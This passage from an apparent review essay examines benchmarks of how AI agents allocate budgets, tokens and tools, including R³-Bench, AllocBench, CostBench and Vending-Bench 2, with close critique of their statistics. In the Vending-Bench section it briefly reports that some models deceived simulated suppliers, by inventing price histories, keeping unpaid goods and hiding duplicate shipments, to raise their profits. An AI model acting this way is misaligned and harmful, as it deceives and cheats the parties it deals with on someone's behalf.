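Models tended to spend small budgets on the wrong problems, and with larger budgets they tended to spend too little on problems they had already begun. Wang and colleagues treat both as failures of allocation, because the model had solved the same problems when it attempted each one alone. But some of these misses were probably bad luck. If a model solves a problem alone in two runs out of five, it will often fail to solve it in a contest, even with the same budget for that problem. Only one annotator read each run, so there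 is no measure of agreement between annotators on the cause of each miss.

In one run, an agent lost a whole contest this way. DeepSeek-Chat, one of two further models in the study, had ten actions for six programming problems. It used five to write and rewrite a program for problem C, three to repair errors, one on a version that compiled and one on a test. The program was wrong, and the agent had not started the other five problems. The oracle would have solved four of them with eight actions. Problem C was in the easy group, so a preference for hard problems does not explain the mistake. The agent responded sensibly to each error but never checked whether its next action would be better used on another problem.

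In the agentic setting, four of the models changed their strategy in response to something new in 38.5% to 63.4% of runs, and GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 never did. Annotators had to support each change with a quotation, so they could have missed changes by models that write little about their plans.

Without tools, every model was less accurate on the last problem than on the first at both budgets, although the order was unrelated to difficulty. An even division would give the first problem 16.7% of the output, but models gave it 16.9% to 23.5% at the larger budget and 20.5% to 52.9% at the smaller one. They seem to have spent their budget on the problems in the order they appeared.

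Working through problems in order does not necessarily lower an agent's total score. If the budget is enough for only two of six equally promising problems, solving the first two is as good as any other choice, though it still produces a strong effect of position. The effect is harmful when a later problem would have used less of the budget or been more likely to succeed. A tester could measure the harm by running the same contest with the problems in several orders and comparing the total scores.

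### Whether general capability predicts allocation

Wang and colleagues conclude that general capability does not predict how well a model uses a shared budget. They compared models' gap ratios on R³-Bench with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than fifty benchmarks into one scale. Across the 12 combinations of setting, domain and budget, the average rank correlation was −0.29, where −1 would mean that more capable models always had smaller gaps.

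This conclusion is too strong for a comparison of five models. With so few, only a perfect rank correlation could have reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Even the strongest result, a correlation of −0.90 for agentic programming at the larger budget, had a p-value of 0.08. The correlations averaged about −0.5 at the larger budget and −0.1 at the smaller one. More capable models may therefore allocate better when the budget is large enough for allocation to matter, but the data are about equally consistent with no relationship.

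### Simple scheduling rules

The best evidence that these models lost points through poor allocation comes from contests in which the harness restricted their choices. Wang and colleagues tested two rules on three models at the smaller agentic budget. The first, the coverage rule, blocks a second action on any problem until the agent has acted on every problem. The second keeps this restriction and, once the agent has covered every problem, lets it check an unchanged answer only once more.

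| Model and domain | No rule | Coverage | Coverage and checking limit | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mathematics | 4.48 | 4.56 | 4.90 | 5.28 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, programming | 2.60 | 4.10 | 3.86 | 4.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, abstract reasoning | 4.36 | 4.32 | 4.72 | 5.06 |
| GLM-5.2, mathematics | 4.48 | 4.04 | 4.20 | 4.58 |
| GLM-5.2, programming | 2.02 | 2.92 | 2.66 | 3.90 |
| GLM-5.2, abstract reasoning | 3.78 | 4.10 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
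| Hy-3, mathematics | 1.80 | 1.64 | 1.58 | 3.38 |
| Hy-3, programming | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.36 | 3.00 |
| Hy-3, abstract reasoning | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 3.14 |

In programming, the coverage rule helped all three models and closed 65% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gap. The scores come from real runs with the same budget, so neither hindsight nor lucky success rates can explain them. In one contest with six problems and seven actions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro without a rule spent six actions on the first two problems and solved two problems in total. With the coverage rule and the checking limit, it tried all six problems and solved four.

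Results in the other domains were mixed. Wang and colleagues suggest that a quick attempt is more informative in programming, where the agent can compile and test its code. A simpler explanation is the size of the budgets. These models had seven or eight actions in programming, which was enough to try every problem. In mathematics and abstract reasoning they had only two or three, which was too few, so the rule merely prevented them from using two actions on the same problem.

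The checking limit could not have taken effect in those two domains either, because it applies only after full coverage. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.34 and 0.40 points higher with it than with coverage alone. Those differences must come from the additional instructions in the prompt or from chance. The smaller differences in the table are therefore weak evidence, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain of 1.50 in programming is far larger.

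### Whether the agent or a solver divides the budget

In R³-Bench, the model decides how to divide the budget, except in the tests of scheduling rules. The agent also decides in USACOArena, Zhou and colleagues' credit-based programming arena, which has 12 problems and gives more points for harder ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted many problems and made more wrong submissions, while GPT-5-Codex attempted few and was usually right. GPT-5-Codex had the highest single score (29 points, compared with 19), but Gemini won about 70% of their contests.

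Zhou and colleagues conclude that Gemini won through better strategy and that GPT-5-Codex averaged low because it allocated its budget and managed risk poorly. This is plausible, but they did not measure what each model could solve alone, so their main evidence that GPT-5-Codex had more ability than it used is a high score in one lucky run. Their budget test also suggests that credits were not the main constraint. Halving the usual limit of 20 million credits cut Gemini's score from 13.2 to 8.3, but doubling it left the score at about 13.0. They infer that Gemini had reached the limit of its ability, but it could also have stopped trying, like the search agent that gave up after about 14 searches whatever its allowance.

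Matches between two copies of Gemini produced very different scores. In the match that Zhou and colleagues examined closely, the result depended heavily on the first problem each copy tried. Early success led a copy to try harder problems, while early failure used up credits and made it too cautious.

Wan and colleagues propose CLEAR, a method in which a small separate model predicts how many tokens each question needs. A solver then searches for the shadow price at which total demand matches the budget, and it gives no tokens to questions that are not worth the tokens they need. The model answering the questions makes no decision about the budget. The table shows accuracy on a mixed set of mathematics questions at two average budgets per question.

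| Division of the budget | 256 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.0% | 21.6% |
| In proportion to predicted length | 0.6% | 22.8% |
| Shortest questions first | 14.2% | 22.8% |
| CLEAR | 14.6% | 22.8% |
| Oracle that knows the true lengths | 19.0% | 26.0% |

Giving more tokens to longer questions was the worst policy when tokens were scarce, because hardly any question received enough. Most of CLEAR's advantage came from abandoning the long questions. A much simpler rule, which gives tokens to the shortest questions first until the budget runs out, did almost as well.

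As with BATS, a good result is evidence about the whole system, not just the model, so a tester should report which part divided the budget.

### When the subtasks depend on one another

The problems in R³-Bench are independent, but subtasks in a single project often depend on each other. Suppose the repair agent must diagnose a bug and then write a fix. Each attempt at the diagnosis has an 80% chance of success, each attempt at the fix has a 20% chance once the diagnosis is right, and the agent must decide in advance how to divide four attempts between them. The table compares this case with two unrelated problems that have the same success rates.

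| Attempts at 80% | Attempts at 20% | Expected number solved if unrelated | Chance that both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.29 | 39% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.32 | 35% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.19 | 20% |

The best division for unrelated problems is two attempts each, but for the repair the agent should make one attempt at the diagnosis and save three for the fix, because the weakest step limits the whole job. Giving up on a hard contest problem loses one point and frees some budget, whereas giving up on a necessary step of the repair wastes the work done on the other steps. A good R³-Bench score is therefore only indirect evidence that an agent can divide a budget among the steps of a project.

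*ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) divides money among the dependent phases of one job. Its coding system plans, breaks the task into parts, writes the program and refines it. Before the system starts, a language model estimates how much money each phase needs to reach about 50% and about 90% of its potential quality. A solver fits curves to these estimates and applies the equal-return rule. One version adds the phases' benefits, while the other multiplies them so that a neglected phase lowers the value of the rest.

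On half its normal budget, the system kept 94.4% of its normal quality with the multiplying version and 88.1% when the language model chose the division directly. To find the source of the difference, Hamri and Talgam-Cohen gave the language model the fitted curves and asked it to divide the money. Its divisions still scored 4.2 to 4.3 points lower than the solver's. The model could apparently estimate the returns on each phase better than it could balance them. Similarly, bandit players improved when a calculator supplied the scores for each option.

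On a separate question-answering system with three phases, the model put about 67% of the money into a first quick answer and 11% into the final synthesis. This split kept 82.9% of normal quality, compared with 92.4% for the solver's split. An equal split, which requires no decision about allocation, did about as well as the solver's.

These figures leave out the spending on estimating the curves, which in coding equaled about a third of the smaller budget. When Hamri and Talgam-Cohen counted it against the budget, the solver still beat direct division at 80% of normal spending. At 50%, its advantage in question answering was no longer statistically significant. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o, but the solver also kept its lead when the much newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the estimates.

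A budget divided in advance cannot be adjusted when a subtask fails. *On Time, Within Budget* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies workflows in which some subtasks cannot start until others have succeeded, and the whole job must finish within a budget and a deadline. Its planner, Monte Carlo Portfolio Planning, chooses which model to use for each available subtask and how many attempts to run in parallel. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Running more attempts now raises that chance but leaves less money for later steps. The planner therefore simulates the rest of the job for each option, carries out the best one, and plans again once it has observed what succeeded.

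In tests on coding and mathematical proof, this planner completed more workflows than an equal division of the budget or a fixed retry rule. The tests drew outcomes from a large set of recorded attempts, and the success rates the planner used came from the same records. Adding considerable error to those rates lowered the completion rate by at most 6.0 percentage points. An agent facing an unfamiliar project has no such records, so it would have to spend some of its budget estimating the success rates.

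The same paper describes AgentTTS, an earlier method in which a language-model agent searches for a way to divide computation among the stages of a complex task. This agent plans the division but does not carry out the stages itself.

| Test or method | Who divides the budget | What it divides | Are the subtasks independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R³-Bench | The agent | Tokens or actions among six problems | Yes |
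| USACOArena | The agent | Credits among 12 problems | Yes |
| CLEAR | An outside solver | Tokens among questions | Yes |
| ZEBRA | An outside solver, using a model's estimates | Money among phases | No |
| AgentTTS | A separate planning agent | Computation among stages | No |
| Monte Carlo Portfolio Planning | An outside planner | Money and time among subtasks | No |

None of these has an agent divide one budget among dependent subtasks as it works. ZEBRA comes closest, with a comparison in which a language model chooses the division, but only once, before any work begins. A direct test could give an agent several bugs in one program, some with a shared cause, and compare how it uses its budget with the best order of repair. The single-problem runs of R³-Bench would not be enough to calculate that order, because the budget needed for each repair would depend on what the agent had already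 learned, fixed or built.

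## Testing when an agent should pay now to save later

R³-Bench gives the agent all six problems at once, but on a long job tasks arrive over time, and some spending pays off only on later ones. Suppose the repair agent meets a crash caused by a damaged configuration file, which costs $4 to fix by hand. A script for such crashes would cost $12 to write and $1 per use, so each use would save $3 and the script would break even at the fourth crash. Fixing the first crash by hand and waiting to see whether the problem returns gives up a saving of $3, while writing the script at once means spending $13 on a $4 repair if the problem never returns.

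Agents that handle recurring requests often have to decide whether to do extra work now to save work later. *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (2026) points out that a model usually repeats the same mechanical work each time a request recurs, and proposes turning that work into reusable programs. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) notes that building such a procedure may take a lot of resources for a single task but be worthwhile across many.

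### Sixty tasks and three tools

*ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tests how well agents decide when to build a tool for later use. The agent receives 60 tasks, one at a time, from eight families of number puzzles, such as finding the last survivor in a counting-out circle. It can build at most three tools, each of which handles one family. When a task comes from a family without a tool, the agent can pass and lose the point, or build a tool and earn the point for that task and every later one in the family. The agent knows that there are eight families but not how often each appears.

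Three of the families are common and five are rare. A common family has a 28.3% chance of supplying each task, so it appears about 17 times, while a rare one has a 3% chance and appears about twice. An agent that waits for a family to repeat before building loses one point. Building for a rare family leaves a common one without a tool, which loses about 17 − 2 = 15 points. In simulations by Wang and Xu, an agent that always built a tool the second time a family appeared scored 43.0 points per stream of tasks, compared with 34.6 for one that built the first time.

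### From coloured balls to working scripts

Wang and Xu present the same decision in four versions.

| Version | What arrives | How the agent commits | What earns the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls | Coloured balls | It writes KEEP | Having kept that colour |
| Claims | Number puzzles | It makes a tool call with no content | Having claimed that family |
| Code | Number puzzles | Its tool call must include a Python function | Having claimed that family, even if the code is wrong |
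| Scripts | Number puzzles | It writes a script and runs it on later puzzles | A correct answer |

All four versions use the same 24 hidden sequences. If the third and seventh balls in a sequence are red, the third and seventh puzzles come from the same family. The same strategy is therefore best in every version, and an unlucky sequence is equally unlucky in all of them, so it is fair to compare a model with itself across versions. The comparison doesn't isolate a single cause, because each step from one version to the next changes several things. Moving from code to scripts, for example, makes the point depend on a correct answer and requires the agent itself to reuse the script.

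The main measure is the share of tools that an agent builds the first time it sees a family.

| Model | Balls | Claims | Code | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

Opus kept a colour at first sight 3 times out of 72, but wrote a script at first sight 71 times out of 72. In one sequence, it explained on the second ball that it was "still gathering information", but on the first puzzle it announced a script without mentioning the limit. It also needed scripts less than the scoring assumes, because it could solve 25% to 38% of these puzzles by hand when given them in isolation. It tried to answer a puzzle without a script only once across all 24 sequences.

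An agent might build early because it can't tell that two puzzles with different cover stories belong to the same family. This probably doesn't explain why Opus and Sol built early, since neither claimed a family at first sight in the claims version, which used the same puzzles.

Sol still waited more often than not when it had to supply code, and stopped doing so only when it had to write working scripts. Wang and Xu therefore place its trigger at the last step. However, the rule they set in advance puts the trigger at the first step that raises the rate by at least 30 points. Both steps clearly affected Sol, whose rate rose by 39 points when code became compulsory and by another 61 when it had to write working scripts. By that rule, its trigger is compulsory code, the same as for the other models.

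The figures for GPT-5.4-mini are less reliable because it wrote few scripts. It wrote none in 13 of the 24 sequences, and its 88% is based on roughly 25 scripts in total.

A test of tool building has to make the agent build tools, because doing well at an abstract allocation game does not establish that an agent will do well at the task the game represents. The ball game alone would have suggested that all four models invest carefully. The game is still useful as a control. Opus's results in it show that the model can follow a waiting strategy, so its haste with scripts must have another cause.

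### Training on the abstract version

Wang and Xu also tried to teach the strategy to a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which built early in every version. They trained it with reinforcement learning on the ball game, then tested it on new sequences.

| Test | First-sight rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Balls | 74% | 6% |
| Reworded versions, such as coins in a chest | 65% | 3% |
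| Claims | 62% | 69% |
| Code | 76% | 67% |
| Scripts | 91% | 95% |

The strategy carried over to new wording but not to number puzzles, and chance could explain the changes in the last three rows. The script result is the most trustworthy of these. In the code version, the trained model failed to make a tool call on 73% of its turns, which counted as passing. Repeated attempts removed this problem in the script version.

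Qwen lost its learned restraint as soon as the puzzles were introduced, before it had to write any code. Its failure therefore doesn't confirm that writing code disrupts allocation, but it does show that practice on an abstract game may not transfer. The result comes from one small model trained only on the ball game. Training it on streams of related programming tasks would be a more direct way to teach the skill.

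Even with balls, the training changed the timing of building much more than the score. The model's score rose from 37.2 to 39.5 points per sequence, a difference that chance could explain. Before training, it did almost as well as Haiku, which scored 37.5 with a first-sight rate of only 28%. An agent can lose points by building too early or too late, so a tester should report points alongside the first-sight rate.

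### What might cause the gap

The experiment shows that changing the form of the task changes when a model commits. Wang and Xu conjecture that the cause is how developers train models to write code. Training sets usually consist of unrelated problems with separate rewards, so a script written for one problem never helps with the next. Penalties for long answers may further encourage a model to solve the current problem as directly as possible.

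This is plausible, but the experiment varies the task, not the training. The code version also adds an instruction to write a correct function that will work on future problems, which could distract the model from the limit. Opus also did not always ignore the future. In one sequence, it justified its first script by saying that "this type may recur", so it had thought about reuse but had not waited for evidence of it.

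A simple follow-up would have the agent commit to a decision before it is asked for the code. If the agent became selective again, deciding and writing the code together was probably the problem. Wang and Xu suggest a similar remedy, splitting the two tasks between two agents, but they did not test it.

Both GPT models also ran with reasoning off, because the interface Wang and Xu used did not accept tools with reasoning on. The setting was the same in every version, so it can't by itself explain the gap between versions. Reasoning might still narrow that gap, and the rates may differ for users who run these models with reasoning on.

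### Whether the agent had reason to save its tools

An agent that knows there are eight families and three tools has some reason to be selective. But it doesn't know that some families are much rarer than others, and without that knowledge, waiting has almost no advantage. When Wang and Xu simulated streams in which every mix of frequencies was equally likely, building a tool at a family's second appearance scored 37.0 points, compared with 36.7 for building at the first.

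Waiting has a large advantage on the real test because of the wide gap between common and rare families and the way Wang and Xu selected the sequences. They kept only sequences with at least one rare family among the first three tasks, which excludes about 61% of random sequences. This selection, which the agent also could not have known about, raises the chance of a rare family on the first task from 15% to about 39%.

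Building at once is therefore a reasonable choice for an agent with this information, even though it scores badly here. This doesn't explain why the same model waits in the ball version but not in the script version, since both prompts disclose the same facts. The paper refers readers to the software for the full script prompt instead of printing it, so the paper alone doesn't show whether that prompt made the limit equally prominent.

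The effect of building early also depends on the size of the limit. With a limit of three tools, Haiku scored 37.5 points with balls and 32.7 with code. With five, it scored 51.0 and 51.5, so building early didn't lower its score. Before treating early building as a mistake, a tester should check that the limit is tight enough for early building to lower the score.

AllocBench scores an agent against a player who knows in advance which three families will be most frequent. On its ball game, Sol scored 78.3% of this hindsight optimum, but it collected as much as a statistical player with only the information Sol had. The missing 21.7% is therefore mostly due to not knowing the future rather than to poor judgement. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), which tests agents on 26 weeks of restocking a simulated inventory, instead uses a reference policy that receives exactly the same observations as the agent.

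In the main test, building a tool uses up one of the three places and nothing else. Wang and Xu added a visible charge in a further test, which they ran only on Haiku. The table shows Haiku's average net points with three tools.

| Charge per tool | Balls | Code | Best possible in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 32.7 | 49.7 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 2.9 | 19.7 |
| 24 | −33.4 | −38.5 | 0.1 |

With balls, Haiku committed at first sight less often as the charge rose, while with code it built immediately at nearly every charge. Wang and Xu conclude that the charge affects its abstract decisions but not its decisions about code. That is true of the timing, but the abstract decisions still scored poorly. At a charge of 24, a tool loses points unless its family appears more than 24 times, and the common families usually appear 13 to 23 times. Buying nothing would have scored zero, but Haiku bought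 at least one tool in every sequence and lost over 30 points on average in both versions.

Reuse is free in all of these tests, so they overstate the benefit of building tools. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) found that reusable procedures add overhead, both from the text the agent must keep in its context and from the extra steps they lead it to take. In the configuration example, if this overhead raised the cost of using the script from $1 to $3, the script would need 12 crashes to break even instead of four.

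### CostBench and changing prices

*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can find the cheapest way to finish a known task and revise its plan when prices change, whereas AllocBench tests a decision about uncertain future work. The agent plans part of a trip, such as the hotel or the transport, by identifying the traveller's preferences, searching for options, filtering them and choosing one. Each step has its own tool with a random price between 15 and 25, and combined tools carry out several consecutive steps. The agent can see every price.

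A combined tool costs the sum of its parts, plus or minus a small random amount. If searching costs 18.40 and the first filter costs 21.10, a tool that does both for 39.35 saves 0.15. The agent has to compare whole routes, because using this tool rules out one that combines the first and second filters. A five-step task has 15 possible routes, since no single tool can do everything, and an eight-step task has 127.

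Liu and colleagues tested ten models from 2025 or earlier. The exact match rate is the share of completed tasks in which the agent used the cheapest sequence of tools. The greedy rule, a simple baseline, always picks the tool with the lowest cost per step.

| Agent | Exact match, five steps | Exact match, eight steps | Average excess cost, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 74.8% | 0.002 |
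| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 35.2% | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 6.3% | 0.108 |
| Greedy rule | 10.8% | 3.4% | 0.269 |

Judging by the excess costs, the exact match rate greatly exaggerates the practical differences. The greedy rule misses the cheapest route nine times out of ten, but it overspends by only about 0.3% on a five-step route that costs about 100. The excess costs leave out runs with redundant tool calls, which wasted far more. Including those runs raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average excess cost from 0.20 to 2.22. Excess cost is therefore the more useful measure to check first for a tester who cares about money. The exact match rate mainly measures whether a model can list many routes and add up their prices accurately. Models also found the cheapest route more often when Liu and colleagues made the price differences larger.

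The environment changes during some tasks. The agent receives a message when a tool stops working or the traveller expresses new preferences. Prices may also change or combined tools disappear without announcement, although the initial prompt tells the agent to check for changes at every step. Price changes reduced performance the most, by about 20 points for GPT-5 and almost 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the hardest price-change setting, GPT-5 matched the best route in only 34.9% of tasks.

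Failed tools altered the best route more than price changes did, but they hurt performance less. Liu and colleagues infer that agents have trouble noticing unannounced changes. Agents may instead struggle because new prices for every tool require more arithmetic than the loss of one tool. Telling half of the agents about the price change would separate the two explanations. An agent that ignored the new prices and kept to its old route would again overspend very little, because a combined tool still costs almost the same as its parts after the change.

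These results are for 2025 models. GPT-5 is still the best performer in the conference version, which Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) published in July, and there appear to be no published CostBench scores for newer models. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models on planning with tools, but it scored whether a plan was correct and how serious its faults were, not whether it was the cheapest. Adding irrelevant tools cut the share of correct complete plans from 79.3% to 67.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 77.2% to 69.9% for Gemini 3 Pro.

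*When Tools Fail* (2026) tests whether agents can revise a plan mid-task in response to tool failures rather than price changes. MiniMax-M2.7 completed 56.5% of tasks without disruption and between 7.25% and 36.5% under four kinds of disruption. Drops this large matter more to a user than a missed exact match in CostBench usually does.

CostBench also simplifies the choice between combined and single tools by making them differ only in price. *CIPO* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at points in realistic tool-use tasks where either was possible. The combined tool led to a better result in 37% of cases, single tools did in 21%, and the rest were about equal. A combined tool reduces the number of decisions, but it can hide an intermediate result the agent needs. In the repair example, a script that diagnoses and patches a configuration file in one step may use fewer resources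 than doing each separately, but the agent can't catch a wrong diagnosis before the patch is applied.

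## Judging long runs with open-ended goals

In AllocBench and CostBench, a program can calculate the best possible result. Nobody can do that for an agent that runs a business for a year or tries to become a better physicist, because there are too many possible plans. Testers usually score such long runs by a single outcome, such as the final bank balance.

### A year with a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, orders stock, moves it from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The prompt tells the agent that only its bank balance after one year counts. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

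The machine costs $2 a day, or $730 for the year, so an agent that sold nothing would run out of money after 250 days. An agent that spends all $500 on its first order has no reserve for the problems Andon Labs built into the test. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. Unsold stock counts for nothing on the last day, so the agent should run its stock down before then.

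Looking for a better supplier is a form of exploration, and it is worth more early in the year. If a new supplier would save $0.20 a can and the machine sells 40 cans a day, finding it on day 30 saves $2,680 by the end of the year, compared with $280 if it is found on day 330.

It is less clear how much the agent's thinking costs the business. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an unofficial summary, lists a charge of $100 per million output tokens and a context limit of 69,000 tokens. Andon Labs puts the output of a run at 60 to 100 million tokens. At that rate, the output would cost $6,000 to $10,000, as much as many of the best models have left at the end. The token count probably includes text that the model rereads, since it works out to 10,000 to 33,000 tokens per message. To tell whether an agent economises on thinking, a tester would need a ledger that lists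 token charges separately.

### What the balance combines

Suppose two agents sell cans at $2 each, and customers want 40 cans a day for 360 days.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per can | $0.80 | $1.20 |
| Days with cans in the machine | 240 | 360 |
| Cans sold | 9,600 | 14,400 |
| Profit before fees | $11,520 | $11,520 |

Agents A and B have identical balances but different weaknesses. Agent A found a cheap supplier but left the machine empty for a third of the year, so it needs to manage its cash and orders better. Agent B always had stock but overpaid for it, so it needs to search or negotiate more.

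Memory and steadiness also affect the balance. In the original *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in irrelevant loops. These failures had no clear connection with when the context window filled up, so running out of memory was probably not the main cause.

Andon Labs reports that the best models on the newer version keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. This comparison can't show how much money each habit earns, because the same models probably also do many other things better.

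Some of those good prices come from deceiving suppliers. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. Money gained this way adds to the balance just as savings from a cheaper supplier do.

Current scores could also be much higher. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times the best average so far. The estimate doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from dealing with suppliers, setting prices or managing stock, so it can't be used as an oracle for any one of these skills.

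### How firmly five runs separate two models

The table shows the top of the leaderboard with the results Andon Labs published in September 2026. Models without a ± figure had six runs each, and the others had five.

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
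| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by $4,333. How convincing that lead is depends on what ± means, which the leaderboard doesn't define. It could be the standard deviation, which measures how much single runs differ. It could also be the standard error, which measures how uncertain the average is and equals the standard deviation divided by √n for n runs. Or it could be half the width of a 95% confidence interval.

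For two averages with standard errors SE₁ and SE₂, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). The next table applies this to each possible meaning and uses Welch's t-test, which allows the two models to have different spreads. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.

| If ± is the | Standard error of the lead | 95% interval for the lead | p |
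|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the runs | $1,052 | $1,800 to $6,900 | 0.006 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | $848 | $2,300 to $6,400 | 0.002 |
| Standard error of the average | $2,353 | −$1,400 to $10,100 | 0.12 |

Astra is therefore clearly ahead unless ± is a standard error. In that case, five runs are too few to be sure, and a tester would need about 13 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of confirming a lead of this size. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 differ by only $245, which is too little to be convincing whatever ± means.

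As in ExplorationBench, the sample size is the number of runs, not messages, because the thousands of messages in each run all belong to one chain of events. The leaderboard also lists 63 models, and the top model on a long list has usually had some luck, so its average would probably fall somewhat if the test were repeated.

Publishing the balance of every run would settle most of this. If all five Astra runs beat all five Opus runs, there would be no need to assume anything about the spread, because two equally good models would produce that result only once in 252 comparisons. Individual balances would also show which runs went badly wrong. An agent that finishes with $10,000 every time has the same average as one that finishes with $12,000 in four runs and $2,000 in the fifth. Their geometric means, which the leaderboard offers as an option, are $10,000 and about $8,400. The first agent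 is the safer choice for somebody who will run only one business.

### Records that would show how the agent spent its money

A simulator can log everything the agent does, which allows a tester to calculate measures that the balance leaves out.

| Record | Measure | A high figure suggests that the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes received and prices paid | Amount paid above the best quote it already had | Ignored what it had found |
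| Lowest price any supplier would accept | Best quote received, minus this price | Stopped searching or negotiating too soon |
| Daily stock and customer demand | Sales lost while a product was out of stock | Ordered too little or too late |
| Daily cash and pending orders | Cash left unused during those shortages | Could have restocked but did not |
| Stock on the last day | What the agent paid for it | Kept buying for too long |

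The two price measures apply Grams and colleagues' distinction between exploration gaps and exploitation gaps. In the earlier example, Agent B would have a high figure on at least one of them, while Agent A would have a high figure for lost sales. If Agent A had plenty of unused cash on days when its machine was empty, its problem was inattention. If it had no cash, it had committed the money elsewhere.

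These measures still rely on hindsight. An agent that keeps $300 in reserve and loses some sales may have made a sensible decision, because suppliers can fail. A tester can check whether the agent was managing its cash by restarting several copies of the run from the same day, some with $200 more in the bank and others with $200 less. If all the copies place the same order, the agent's cash balance isn't influencing its spending.

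### Goals that the agent has to interpret

The vending agent has a precise goal, whereas *Aspire* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with goals as vague as the ones people set themselves, such as becoming a better physicist. The agent has to improve an AI system, and it decides what the goal requires, what data to collect, and whether to retrain the model or rewrite its harness. It also has to make its own tests and decide when to use them. *Aspire* then scores the improved system on 520 questions and tasks that experts wrote for six such goals. The agent never sees these questions and tasks.

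If the agent could see these items, it could train for them directly, and the score would no longer depend on how well it had interpreted the goal. Hiding the items prevents this, but the score then partly measures whether the agent's interpretation matches the experts'. An agent that takes "better physicist" to mean designing better experiments could succeed at that and get no credit if the hidden items test theory. Each goal also has fairly few items. If the six goals have equal shares, each has about 87, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points.

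Wu and colleagues found that agents could carry out the whole process of training a model or editing a harness, but that gains from training were rare and unstable. Even the best harness an agent produced did worse than Qwen-Agent, a harness built by people. Agents often trained on unsuitable data and relied on their own overly narrow tests, so improvements on those tests didn't carry over to the hidden items. Continuing to search and train sometimes undid earlier gains.

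An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement's *PostTrainBench* (2026) describes a test version of this job with an explicit target, in which a coding agent receives a base model, a named benchmark and ten hours on one graphics processor. The test's models and time limits differ from Aspire's, so comparing scores between the two would not isolate the effect of a vague goal.

*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares vague and explicit goals within one set-up. Qwen3.8-27B, running in a very simple harness, tries to improve itself in up to ten rounds of three hours each. The prompt asks it to improve in general, to improve a broad ability such as knowledge, or to improve on a named benchmark whose scores it may check along the way. The benchmarks are AIME 2026 (competition mathematics), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work in a computer terminal) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

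| Benchmark | At the start | General goal | Matching broad goal | Named benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 53.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 12.4% | 9.0% | 14.6% | 18.0% |
| SimpleQA | 82.0% | 77.2% | 88.0% | 65.6% |

The explicit goal appears to help with mathematics and terminal work, but the differences are tiny. AIME has 30 problems, so the gain from 53.3% to 60.0% is only two problems. Qu and colleagues describe the scores as averages of three attempts, but every published AIME score equals a whole number of problems out of 30. Averages of three attempts would rarely all do so, so the scores may count each problem only once. On Terminal-Bench, the gain from the starting score to the score with the explicit goal is five tasks out of 89. The run with the goal of using tools better gained 16.7 points in mathematics, while the run with the goal of reasoning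 better gained none, another sign that luck plays a large part.

SimpleQA has 500 questions, so its results are harder to attribute to luck in the questions. The run that was given the benchmark's name and offered feedback finished 22 points lower than the run given the vague goal of using knowledge accurately. But each condition had only one run, so one bad change to the harness could have caused the whole difference. The comparison also changes both the goal and the feedback. A run that names the benchmark but withholds its scores would separate their effects.

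The successful knowledge run shows why testers should measure more than progress toward the stated goal. The agent raised its SimpleQA score to 85.0% by changing its harness, then to 88.0% by training on 48 examples it had written. Meanwhile, its score on GPQA Diamond's science questions fell from 65.2% to 53.0%, although it was prompted to preserve its other abilities.

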